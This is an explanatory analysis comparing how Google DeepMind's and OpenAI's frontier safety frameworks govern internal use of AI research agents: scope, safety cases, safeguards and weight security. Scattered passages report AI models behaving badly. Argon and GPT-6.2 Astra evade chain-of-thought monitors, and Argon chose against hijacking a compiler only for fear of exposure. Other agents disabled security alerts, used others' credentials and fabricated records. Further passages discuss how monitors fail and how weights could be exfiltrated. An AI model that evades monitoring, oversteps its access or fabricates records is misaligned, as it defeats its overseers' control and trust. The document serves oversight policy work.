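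According to thezvi, Google's summary of its safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds" for Argon. The phrase covers all of Google's risk areas, so the thresholds in doubt may not include the research levels. Google's framework covers models that have reached a critical level and models that have not, but it has no separate rule for a model that may have reached one. The stealth level is clearer in such cases because its definition is based on what Google cannot rule out.

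According to thezvi, Argon's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, is readable by default. But when Argon has a motive to, it can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This is evidence of the kind of ability that the stealth level describes, and it would also have been relevant to the higher misalignment level that Google DeepMind dropped after version 3.0. The drop in performance is somewhat reassuring because the research tasks that matter most are hard.

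OpenAI judges each category separately, so Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity does not show where the model stands on self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn. The statement makes it unlikely that OpenAI considers any of its models Critical in self-improvement, but it is not a finding under the framework, which concerns what a model can do rather than what is happening now. The lagging indicator also depends only on speed, so a model could meet it while people still directed the research.

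It is harder to judge whether the High threshold has been reached. In September OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the policy post described AI systems doing research tasks that had taken specialists several days. If every OpenAI researcher can hand over tasks of that length, the benefit begins to resemble that of having an engineer as an assistant.

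The claim may fall short of High. An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, and a good engineer can run a project for months, which is much harder than finishing a task in a few days. The intern claim is also about the length and kind of task a system can complete, whereas High is about how much the whole research staff gains. A system could complete three-day tasks and still add little if researchers had to spend two days checking each result. The hundredfold growth in internal coding that Transformer reported shows how much OpenAI uses its models, but not how much faster its research has become.

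The intern claim therefore does not establish that a model has reached the High threshold, but it makes this plausible enough that the Safety Advisory Group should have asked for more than automated test scores. If the group decided that the model was below the threshold, its reasons should include an estimate of how much time researchers save after accounting for the time they spend checking and correcting the model's work.

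Outsiders can look for such reasons in the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a major model. OpenAI promises to publish the evaluations for each category and its reasons for deploying, but only for "major deployments", and it may redact them. Google does not promise in its framework to publish such findings, although it does publish reports such as the one on Argon. The framework provides for sharing information with governments if a model poses a serious risk that Google has not reduced. If either company kept a research model entirely internal, it could decide that the model was below the threshold without telling the public.

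These decisions would be easier to check if every company calculated the same measure in the same way. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, and developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A company can calculate perplexity before any researcher uses the model, so a threshold based on it would avoid the delay in Google's acceleration level.

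Perplexity alone would be a poor guide to research ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, both reasoning models, so perplexity might miss much of the progress that the Critical threshold is meant to catch. OpenAI has published the trend in its models' perplexity, but outsiders cannot verify the values, which come from its internal code.

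## Judging whether an internal use is covered

When a model has reached a research threshold, Google requires a review for some internal uses and exempts the rest. OpenAI first has to decide whether a deployment falls under its framework.

### The scope clauses

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". High-risk internal deployments are those for "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

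Google's duty to reduce risk through safeguards depends on which threshold the model has reached. At the misuse thresholds, Google requires these safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". At the research thresholds and the tracked level for stealth, it requires them "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". The separate condition for the security of the weights has no such exemptions, so Google has to protect a model at a research threshold against theft even if staff only use it to draft memos.

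These clauses leave a gap in how they cover one of Google's own examples. Suppose a model has reached the cyberattack threshold but none of the research or stealth levels, and Google engineers use it to rebuild the system that controls access to the company's servers. This use is high-risk by definition because the system is internal security infrastructure. But the review of high-risk uses applies only to models at the research and stealth levels, so Google could start the work without a review.

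OpenAI begins with the deployment. Its framework covers a new or changed deployment if the system might plausibly cross one of the capability thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally;
- an agentic system, including "significant agents deployed only internally", if it amounts to "a substantial increase in the capability frontier";
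- a significant change in the conditions under which an existing model runs, if the old reports no longer fit;
- an update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Only the second example mentions internal use. Since these are examples, the general rule could also cover an internal system that is not an agent, but this is unclear because OpenAI does not define "deployment".

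OpenAI also does not specify whose frontier it means or what counts as a substantial increase. Suppose it reviews a new research agent in March and is running ten times as many copies by June. The agent is no more capable than before, so the second example no longer applies, and the expansion would need a new review only if it counted as a significant change in conditions. OpenAI's illustrations of such a change are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features, none of which is much like running more copies.

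### Size or purpose

Google DeepMind used "large scale" as its test for internal use in version 3.0 of its framework, and OpenAI still uses "large-scale internal deployment" for models at High capability in cybersecurity. Neither company defines the term. Scale could mean the number of employees using the model, copies running, actions taken or chips used. If 20 researchers run 5,000 copies of an agent, the deployment is small by headcount but large by every other measure.

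A size test helps estimate how often something might go wrong, because rare failures add up. Suppose a model takes a harmful, unauthorised action once in every million tasks. If 10,000 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, this will happen about once every five days. If 20 researchers use it at the same rate, it will happen about once every seven years. But a model that can only read email can do far less damage with each failure than one that can edit training code, so purpose is a better guide than size to how bad a failure would be.

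Google now decides which internal uses need a review based on their purpose, and considers deployment size during the review. Google DeepMind notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk. A small research pilot thus gets a review but may pass more easily. A very large deployment for an ordinary purpose may never be reviewed, so its size would not be considered.

Purpose is also harder to check than size. Usage logs show how many people use a model, but its purpose depends on how the team describes it, and that description can go out of date. Staff might be using a documentation assistant to write training code six months after its launch. Google does not specify whether a "use case" is the purpose at launch or what staff actually do, and it has no rule for reclassifying a deployment whose use has changed.

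Google also does not say who decides whether a deployment is high-risk. Its governance function judges the risk of a deployment only after someone has classified it as high-risk. The framework would allow the team that wants to use the model to make that classification, and it does not require a written reason. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and the company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. This arrangement is better, but it works only if someone raises the doubt with the group, and a team that is confident its agent is not "significant" has no reason to do so.

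### Where development ends

Google exempts "further development" but does not define it, and almost everything a model does when it does AI research could be described as developing something. However, Google lists automating machine-learning research as a type of deployment. If model A writes the training code for model B, Google is developing B and deploying A, so the exemption covers B's training but not A's work on it.

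The distinction is less clear when a model works on itself. Google's glossary treats checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training, as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If last week's checkpoint writes the exercises for this week's training, Google could call the whole process further development of a single model. If a separate model wrote the same exercises, that would be a deployment, even though a flaw in them would do the same damage.

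A company could also describe a pilot as a test. Google does not explain when testing becomes use, but a reasonable sign is whether the company keeps the work. Researchers who measure an agent's code and then delete it are testing the agent, but if they merge the code into the system that trains the next model, they are using the agent, even if they call the project a test.

OpenAI depends less on this boundary. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will select a checkpoint for the framework to cover before any external release. OpenAI can therefore assess a model before anyone deploys it, but the decision relies on its own forecast. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not the model is deployed. The boundary still matters at the High level, where OpenAI requires security controls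 during development but other safeguards only before deployment.

### Five cases

Each of the following invented cases involves a new, unreleased model that no earlier report covers. The model has reached Google's acceleration level or, at OpenAI, High in self-improvement. The table gives the most natural reading of each framework's text, including Google's earlier version for comparison.

| Use | Google 3.0, "large scale" | Google 3.1, "high-risk" | OpenAI version 2 |
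|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant for all staff | Covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Coding agent for 3,000 engineers | Covered | Depends on what they build | Covered if it substantially raises the frontier |
| 20-person pilot of an autonomous research agent | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered if it substantially raises the frontier |
| Model grading another model's training | Unclear | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
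| Model in a training pipeline with no human users | Unclear | Probably covered, despite the wording | Covered if it substantially raises the frontier |

Some employees use the model only as a chat assistant, which cannot run code or use other tools. Most of this use has no plausible link to a severe threat, so Google's current test does not cover it. Use by AI researchers is harder to judge, because they may ask for experiment designs and paste the suggested code into their own work. "Automating" suggests that the model does the research, whereas an assistant only advises. But the assistant's help may be part of the speed-up that put the model over the threshold.

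The example about internal agents in OpenAI's framework does not apply because the assistant is not an agent. If OpenAI plans to release the model later, the framework covers it as a frontier model and requires tests "prior to deployment". OpenAI does not specify whether that means before staff start using the model or before the public does. If OpenAI never plans to release the model, only the general rule could apply.

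Suppose Google gives the coding agent to 3,000 engineers, of whom 100 work on model-training code and the rest work on products such as maps. The 100 engineers' use is close to Google's example of automating research. Google could treat the rollout as one release, which would make all of it high-risk, or divide it and review only the part for the 100. The glossary supports either reading. Dividing it makes sense only if Google also prevents the other 2,900 from using the agent to change training code, because otherwise they could use it for the same work without a review.

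For OpenAI, 3,000 users would help show that the agent is "significant", but its abilities must also go substantially beyond what came before. A slightly better version of last year's agent would probably fall outside the framework. If the model is also High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and deployment to 3,000 engineers would very likely count as large-scale.

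**The research pilot** is the clearest case under version 3.1, because an agent that chooses experiments, runs them and acts on the results matches Google's second example. The definition requires only "the potential to enable" a severe threat, so the agent does not have to succeed at automating research.

OpenAI's clause about internal agents also fits the pilot well if the agent is a substantial advance, which is when a company would be most likely to run such a pilot. But OpenAI's requirement for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cybersecurity capability might not apply, because deployment to 20 people is hardly large-scale unless OpenAI measures scale by the agent's copies or actions.

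In reinforcement learning, a second model, the grader, can score the answers of the model in training, which learns to produce whatever scores well. If the grader gave slightly better marks to code with a particular security flaw, the new model could learn to write that flaw. This could plausibly enable a severe threat, so Google's general definition can cover the grader. Google's examples cover it less clearly, because scoring answers is only one step in research and a reviewer might not call it automation. Google could also invoke the exemption for further development if the grader is an earlier checkpoint of the model in training.

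OpenAI's text fits a grader poorly because a grader only returns a score, which makes it hard to call an agent. The framework would ordinarily require no additional safety measures for a grader fine-tuned from a model below High. Stix and colleagues also expect small, specialised internal systems to pose little severe risk in most cases, but they make an exception for models that monitor other AI systems. A grader deserves similar caution because an error in its judgement can pass into another model.

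**The model in the pipeline.** Suppose a model monitors a training run overnight, restarts it after failures, changes its settings and filters the data, all without instructions from an employee. Google's glossary defines a deployment as a release to "Google employees". The better reading is that this covers the model, because the engineers who own the pipeline are its users. A literal reading would exempt the model from review because no employee uses it. That would undermine Google's own example, since the more fully a model automates research, the fewer people use it directly. Stix and colleagues avoid the problem by defining internal deployment as making a system available for "access and/or usage" exclusively for the organisation that built it, without mentioning employees.

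OpenAI's framework does not require an agent to have human users, so a sufficiently advanced pipeline model would count, although the three-stage scheme that OpenAI described in November 2026 might place it in research rather than internal deployment. OpenAI may eventually cover such cases through rules on training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a rule could cover both the grader and the pipeline model as parts of the run, whether or not either counted as a deployment. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would establish this requirement.

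## What Google DeepMind requires in writing before internal use

Under version 3.1, an internal use that Google classes as high-risk goes through much the same procedure as an external release if the model has reached a research threshold or the tracked level for stealth. Google develops safeguards, tests them, assesses the remaining risk and submits the result for review before the use begins. It may revise its documents while the use continues.

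### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Google DeepMind gives examples of safeguards for these thresholds. It could restrict what the model can reach or do ("limiting affordances"), for instance by letting it read the training code but not change it. It could also audit the model, train it to behave as its developers intend, or monitor it and pass alarms to someone able to step in. None of these is compulsory. Google may choose the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold, so a reader cannot tell from the framework what protections a future research agent will have.

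Google then tests the safeguards with automated evaluations, red teaming (people deliberately attacking them) and threat modelling (working out how harm could come about). It commits to considering internal as well as external deployment, which is useful because a filter that stops customers from getting dangerous information does little to contain an agent running code on Google's servers.

The result is a residual risk assessment, which Google defines as evaluating the risk that remains once it has implemented "all planned mitigation strategies". An assessment can therefore seem sound even if a safeguard it relies on is unfinished or switched off, so anyone judging an internal use should compare the safeguards in the assessment with those in operation on the day the use began.

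The glossary describes the assessment as a "process" and does not explicitly require Google to write it down. In practice, though, a governance function could hardly review it without a written version.

### What the assessment can weigh

Google lists factors that the assessment "could" take into account, and each supports a different argument for going ahead. A hypothetical research agent might complete 2,000 tasks a day and, in testing, try something forbidden, such as editing another team's files, once in every 10,000 tasks. Google could then expect one attempt every five days.

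Google might argue that its safeguards would stop these attempts, citing tests that suggest neither outsiders nor the model itself can get around them. But if a monitor catches 95% of attempts, one gets through every 100 days. The 95% is also only as reliable as the attempts Google used to measure it, since a monitor that catches clumsy attempts may miss careful ones. According to thezvi, Google considers monitoring a model's written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training models directly against its monitors to keep that reasoning informative. Even so, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to.

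The assessment can also cover how likely the safeguards are to fail and what would happen if they did. For example, an engineer might switch off the monitor for a week because it slows down experiments, and nothing would catch the agent's one or two attempts during that week. Google could argue that it would recover if the agent had deleted files, because it can restore them from a backup, but not if the agent had put a subtle flaw into the next model's training data and nobody had noticed. Google also takes into account improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, which is a reason to leave a margin.

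Google can also argue that limiting the scope of the deployment reduces the risk. If it limits the agent to 200 tasks a day, one attempt gets past the monitor about every 1,000 days. Google's example of small, private deployments suits misuse better than misalignment, because every internal deployment is private, yet an internal agent may have far more access than any customer's copy.

Finally, Google can consider the model's tendency to misbehave and its record of past incidents. A good record supports the argument that the model will rarely try anything harmful, while a bad one means the safeguards must be stronger. If a new version of the agent attempted something forbidden once in 1,000 tasks, the monitor would have to catch 99.5% of attempts to keep the old rate of one miss every 100 days.

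Such a record is hard to establish for a new model, and tests can mislead if the model suspects it is being watched. thezvi quotes Argon deciding not to hijack a compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but for a reason that would not apply if it expected nobody to find out.

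The calculations above also treat the model's record and the monitor's catch rate as independent, which they may not be. A model that is good at hiding misbehavior would appear to misbehave less often in tests and would also evade the monitor more often, so both figures would be too optimistic.

For misuse, Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with weaker protections, releasing Google's model adds little risk. Google's list of factors for research and misalignment omits this one, which makes sense because a poorly protected model at another company does not make it safer to let Google's model edit Google's training code. The list is not exhaustive, though, so Google has not ruled out the comparison.

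### What the safety case adds

At the two research thresholds, Google supplements the assessment with a safety case, but it does not explain how the safety case differs from the assessment. For a safety case about research or misalignment, Google suggests only considerations that the assessment already covers, such as the model's tendencies and the strength of the safeguards relative to the model's abilities.

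A safety case should add a structured argument whose steps a reviewer can check individually. An assessment might report the monitor's 95% catch rate and a good test record, then conclude that the risk is low. In a safety case, Google would have to make a specific claim, for instance that the agent can write and run training experiments on one computing cluster without an unacceptable risk of severe harm. It might argue that the agent cannot change the next model's training code unless an engineer approves the change. The evidence would have to show that engineers read the changes they approve. If each engineer approves 300 a day, a reviewer can reject that step, and the case fails unless another argument supports the claim.

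Besides sabotage and theft, the safety case has to address the danger for which the acceleration level is named, which is that research could move too fast for safety testing. Google set the research thresholds at the point where a model may reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and even a perfectly obedient model could do that by speeding up research too much. Google's example safeguards restrict, monitor or train the model, or prevent misuse, but none addresses speed. Google would have to argue instead that it tests new models often enough to keep up, or that it will slow the work when it cannot.

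Google DeepMind will consider the safeguards adequate if they reduce "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the proposed deployment to an acceptable level. It does not specify the baseline for measuring that increase. For internal use, the natural baseline is Google doing the same research without the model. If Google instead compared each model with the one it replaces, it could approve a series of small increases that together would be unacceptable.

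### The lighter duty at the tracked level

The tracked level for stealth requires periodic risk assessments but no safety case, and Google does not say how often the assessments must happen. The general procedure also applies, so Google has to review the risk before a high-risk internal use begins.

At the tracked level, Google can also accept the risk without showing that its safeguards work, if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would create a material risk of significant harm. The conditions for the research thresholds do not allow this. Evidence of good behaviour can therefore be enough on its own at the tracked level. This is odd, because a model reaches that level by being able to understand its situation and evade basic oversight, and those abilities make evidence of good behaviour less trustworthy.

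It is also hard to tell how much risk Google would accept here. frontierrisk points out that Google does not explain how "significant" harm, which the tracked levels cover, differs in practice from "severe" harm, which the critical levels cover.

### Security for the model's weights

Google's parallel duty to protect the model's weights applies to every internal use. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 3 for a model at the acceleration level and Security Level 4 for one at the automation level. These security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 is meant to withstand organised criminals and insiders, and level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states.

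Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not its list of concrete measures, so two companies could both claim level 3 with quite different protections. For level 3, Google mentions stronger infrastructure, barriers to copying data out, and measures that prevent "unilateral access", which is when one employee can get at the weights alone. For level 4, it adds isolating the weights, strengthening data centres and leaving attackers fewer ways in. Google also acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for research and misalignment risks.

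Google can meet the security condition without reaching the recommended level. It may judge its existing security adequate if, for example, that security matches or exceeds the protection of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". If Google's model had reached the acceleration level but Google protected it only to level 2, and two rivals protected similar models to the same level, Google could decide that level 2 is enough.

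Google's reason is that tighter security does little good unless the rest of the industry adopts it, since a thief who fails at Google can steal from a rival. It stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4. But if every company reasons this way, none has to move first. The reasoning also fails for another danger that Google's security is meant to prevent, a model copying itself out of the company, because weak security at a rival does not make that escape any less harmful.

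The table compares the requirements for a high-risk internal use at each threshold.

| | Stealth tracked level | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk assessment | Before use and periodically | Before use | Before use |
| Safety case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to reduce | Significant | Severe | Severe |
| Can the model's good tendencies suffice without proof that safeguards work? | Yes | No such alternative | No such alternative |
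| Recommended security | No level named | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Can matching comparable models' security suffice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Updates and the missing expiry date

After a deployment starts, Google "may" update its assessments, safety cases and safeguards in response to incidents and "post-market monitoring", a term for products on sale. For an internal agent, the equivalent would be alerts from its monitors and reports from the staff who work with it. Google must submit a safety case for review again if it makes a material change to it. It has no similar rule for a residual risk assessment without a safety case, so at the tracked level new evidence may not reach the reviewers until the next periodic assessment.

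No document expires on a set date. If a team approved in March replaces its agent with a more capable checkpoint in June, Google would normally still regard it as the same model. Google could keep using the March safety case unless its lighter checks after post-training led someone to judge the change material. A reader should check which version the safety case names and what access the agent had at the time. A safety case would ordinarily not cover an agent given new permissions, but Google does not state this rule.

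### No template and no numerical limit

Google provides no template for either document, and its framework would permit one of two pages or one of 60. Flynn and colleagues describe safety case reviews as involving "detailed analyses", which is about the only indication of how thorough Google expects them to be. Anthropic's experience suggests that a serious attempt can take a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, describes six months of analysis, information from hundreds of people and a 60-page result.

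Google also sets no numerical limit on risk. In the invented example, a forbidden action gets past the monitor every 100 days, and the framework does not settle whether that is acceptable. The answer would depend on what the agent can do each time it succeeds. Google DeepMind says that safeguards should be proportionate to the model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", which allows a reviewer to weigh a safeguard's drawbacks against its benefits. A numerical limit would be hard to justify while nobody can reliably estimate how often a model will misbehave. Without one, two reviewers could agree on every fact in a safety case and still reach different decisions.

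### What Google has published

The framework does not require Google to publish its assessments or safety cases. Google's aim of informing governments covers only an "unmitigated and material risk", so it would not apply when a safety case succeeds.

In practice, Google publishes reports on models that it releases. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain full results and plans for safeguards. In late July 2026, the page listed only one report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

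Google does not appear to have published a standalone safety case for any internal use. The framework's glossary cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, as a reference on safety cases.

For Argon, version 3.1 may not have required a safety case for internal research. In the summary thezvi quotes, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google did not name either research threshold. If it treats only the tracked level as reached, the lighter duty applies.

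A section of the Argon report may serve this purpose. Google DeepMind calls it a "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risks and sets out its scope, details and key assumptions over about eleven pages. The report also assesses the model's alignment, including its tendency to cheat or overreach, which is the kind of evidence needed for the framework's factor on the model's tendencies. To use the report as a record for a particular internal use, a reader should check whether the stated scope includes Google's own research agents and whether the assumptions hold for those agents' permissions.

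## What OpenAI requires in writing before internal use

OpenAI uses two documents to cover what Google puts into one assessment. A Capabilities Report sets out what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report sets out how OpenAI will keep the remaining risk low. OpenAI must write a Capabilities Report for any internal research agent that the Preparedness Framework covers. The required contents of a Safeguards Report are less clear for a model that is High only in self-improvement, because different passages of version 2 of the framework support different answers.

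### The Capabilities Report

Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, it runs its automated tests and compiles a document for the Safety Advisory Group with the results and any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. OpenAI previously called this document the Preparedness Scorecard.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, shows what the report might contain for AI research. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. OpenAI's September claim about a research intern had left open whether its models had reached High, and the new rating settled this for Astra. OpenAI called Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the threshold, so an earlier model that it used only internally might have reached it first.

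thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's descriptions of five tests. In two initial tests, the model looks for the cause of failed OpenAI research experiments and writes small programs that have to run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In the other three, it tries to train a small language model more quickly, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions.

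None of these tests measures the benefit to researchers that defines the High threshold, and thezvi considers them good enough only when combined with experience from internal use. But the Capabilities Report is due before deployment, when there is little such experience. OpenAI could run a short trial in which researchers use the agent on real problems and then discard its work, and include in the report how much time the agent saved them.

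The report should also mention signs that the model recognised the tests. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra.

### The Safeguards Report

If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI works out the plausible ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one it chooses safeguards, a method of measuring how well each safeguard works, and a minimum result, or "efficacy threshold". According to OpenAI, the Safeguards Report should then include four things:

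- the ways in which severe harm could come about in this deployment, each matched with the safeguards and security controls that address it;
- details of how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the risk that remains;
- any notable limitations of the information.

Google's framework does not ask for minimum results or a statement of limitations, so OpenAI's report should be easier to check. If OpenAI decides beforehand that a monitor has to catch 99% of test attacks and the monitor catches only 96%, a reviewer will easily see the shortfall.

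The report covers "planned" safeguards, as Google's assessment does, but the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to judge the safeguards "in place".

OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones. This makes sense for a slightly updated chatbot, but an internal research agent needs more new safeguards, because a filter that blocks customers' questions about weapons won't stop the agent from deleting a log. OpenAI also has its Safety Advisory Group consider, in every risk category, the risk that other companies' models already create, whereas Google lists that factor only for misuse.

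### Five claims about a misaligned model

OpenAI lists five claims that a report could support about the risk of a model causing harm on its own. The report must cover each known and plausible route to severe harm with at least one of these claims.

Under "lack of autonomous capability", OpenAI would argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, citing tests of how long and how well it works unaided. This claim is hard to make for a research agent, which is useful because it can work unaided. The claim could still hold for a particular danger if, for instance, the agent can finish a day's coding but loses track of any plan that takes a month.

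Two other claims concern the model's behavior. "Value alignment" means that the model avoids harm in new situations even without instructions. "Instruction alignment" means that it reliably follows instructions, including vague ones, and that those instructions rule out severe harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent was apparently trying to obey, so this was a failure of instruction alignment. In the same post, OpenAI reported that AI auditors, which search for ways to make a model misbehave, had found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Because auditors look for the worst case, these examples do not show how often such things happen. But both claims depend on the model behaving well "consistently", and the examples make that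 hard to defend.

"Reliable and robust system oversight" means that monitors and people would detect and stop harmful actions. OpenAI suggests having a second AI watch the agent, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping logs that nobody can edit. Testers could pose as the agent and try to get harmful actions past the monitor, or train a hostile agent to do so. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning in some tests, though he thinks monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

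"System architecture" means the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. OpenAI could limit the model's internet connection, credentials and files, and check the limits with "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break through weaker copies of the real controls. If it cannot break through the weaker copies, the real controls will probably hold. OpenAI has to balance these limits against usefulness, because a research agent needs access to code and computing power.

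The claims about oversight and architecture are the most useful for a research agent because they do not depend on the agent's good intentions. OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, but its rule allows a single claim to cover a route to harm. A careful report would cover each route with at least two claims, in case one fails.

### How close this is to a safety case

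A Safeguards Report has most of the parts of a safety case. OpenAI uses the word "claims", the test results are evidence, and the report begins an argument by matching each route to harm with its safeguards. But OpenAI does not require an overall claim about a defined use, or an argument that connects the parts. A report could meet all four requirements by listing dangers, safeguards and scores, without explaining how these show that the risk is acceptable.

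Version 2 never uses the term "safety case". It mentions a "Safeguards case" once, without defining it, in a passage about models that undermine their own safeguards. So an internal use does not breach version 2 merely because nobody wrote a safety case for it. OpenAI says in a footnote that its two reports parallel Anthropic's policy. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

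### What a High research agent needs

OpenAI's table of thresholds lists different safeguards for each category.

| Threshold reached | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | High standard | Before external deployment | None listed |
| High, cybersecurity | High standard | For external deployment | For "large-scale internal deployment" |
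| High, self-improvement | High standard | None listed | None listed |
| Critical, any category | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Same halt | Same halt |

If only the self-improvement row applied, OpenAI could secure an agent's weights and then let the agent rewrite the company's training code without a monitor. But under a general clause, covered systems at High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys them. The dispute is over whether that clause requires anything beyond what the row does.

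There are good reasons to think it does not. OpenAI wrote a misalignment requirement into the cybersecurity row and could have done the same for self-improvement. The general clause also refers to the "associated" risk, and the table describes High self-improvement as a milestone rather than a disaster. At that milestone, AI research may be starting to accelerate, and OpenAI should already have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. On this narrow reading, strong security is the appropriate response to a warning sign, and OpenAI can leave protection against a misaligned agent until later.

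A broad reading can be argued for because OpenAI states the general rule in four places without exempting any category, but calls the entries in the table "guidelines". OpenAI also requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development, so a company that has only the security controls has met only part of the rule. And OpenAI says it chooses safeguards based on how harm could happen in the proposed deployment. An agent with access to training code could plausibly do harm without being stolen.

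The broad reading is more persuasive about documentation: OpenAI should write a Safeguards Report for such an agent and consider misalignment in it. A report that dealt only with theft would be hard to defend. The narrow reading is more persuasive about safeguards, because nothing in the row requires any particular misalignment safeguard. OpenAI could satisfy both readings by adding safeguards or by explaining in the report why a misaligned agent could not cause severe harm in this deployment.

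The security controls might provide some of the same protection. OpenAI says they protect against "external and internal adversaries", and they include access limited to what a job requires, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call at all hours to respond to alerts. If OpenAI treats the agent as a potential internal adversary, these controls would limit the damage it could do. But several of them, such as multi-factor authentication on managed devices, are clearly written for employees and would do little to contain an agent that misuses access OpenAI has given it.

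How OpenAI treats its newest models fits the broad reading. It expanded misalignment monitoring for GPT-6.2, and its threat model for self-improvement, as thezvi quotes it, covers research agents that corrupt results or act without permission. For GPT-6 Astra, it had already set up a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". However, both Astra models are also Critical in cybersecurity, so these steps don't show what OpenAI thinks self-improvement alone requires.

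Many research agents will be good enough at writing code to reach High in cybersecurity too, and OpenAI will then need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but not for small pilots. It is somewhat unclear whether the cybersecurity row applies to every High model, because the risk column ties the danger of a model getting past sandboxes and monitors to "Long-range Autonomy", while the safeguards column does not mention that condition. The row later became the subject of a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

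### The route through long-range autonomy

OpenAI also lists a separate case for requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report, which is when a model has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked category. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that is enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This ability is one of OpenAI's "research categories", which are dangers that the company studies but has no thresholds for.

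This fits research agents better than the cybersecurity row does because it has no size condition. It would apply to a pilot with 20 users and to a pipeline that runs with no users. It also rules out the easiest of the five claims, that the model cannot act alone, since OpenAI could hardly argue this in a report that is required because the model can act alone.

OpenAI weakens this by calling it a "potential response" and saying it will decide later how the category should affect its governance, including milestones for internal deployment. A reviewer could call a missing report a departure from OpenAI's stated plan, but would have a harder time calling it a breach.

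The definition is also hard to apply to self-improvement. It is clear what realising a High threat means in cybersecurity, because a cyberattack either happens or does not. The High threat in self-improvement is faster research. An agent that runs a month of useful experiments alone has arguably brought that about, but someone at OpenAI could argue that the definition requires an ability to cause direct harm. The disagreement does not matter if the agent can also cause direct harm.

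### The halt at Critical

Section 4.4 of the framework covers models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI says these models "should be treated with extreme caution" and that its approach must address malicious people inside and outside the company as well as misaligned models.

The table also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Version 2 contains no such standard, and its appendix of example safeguards covers only High. Read literally, this means development would stop as soon as a model reached Critical in self-improvement and would not resume until OpenAI had written the standard.

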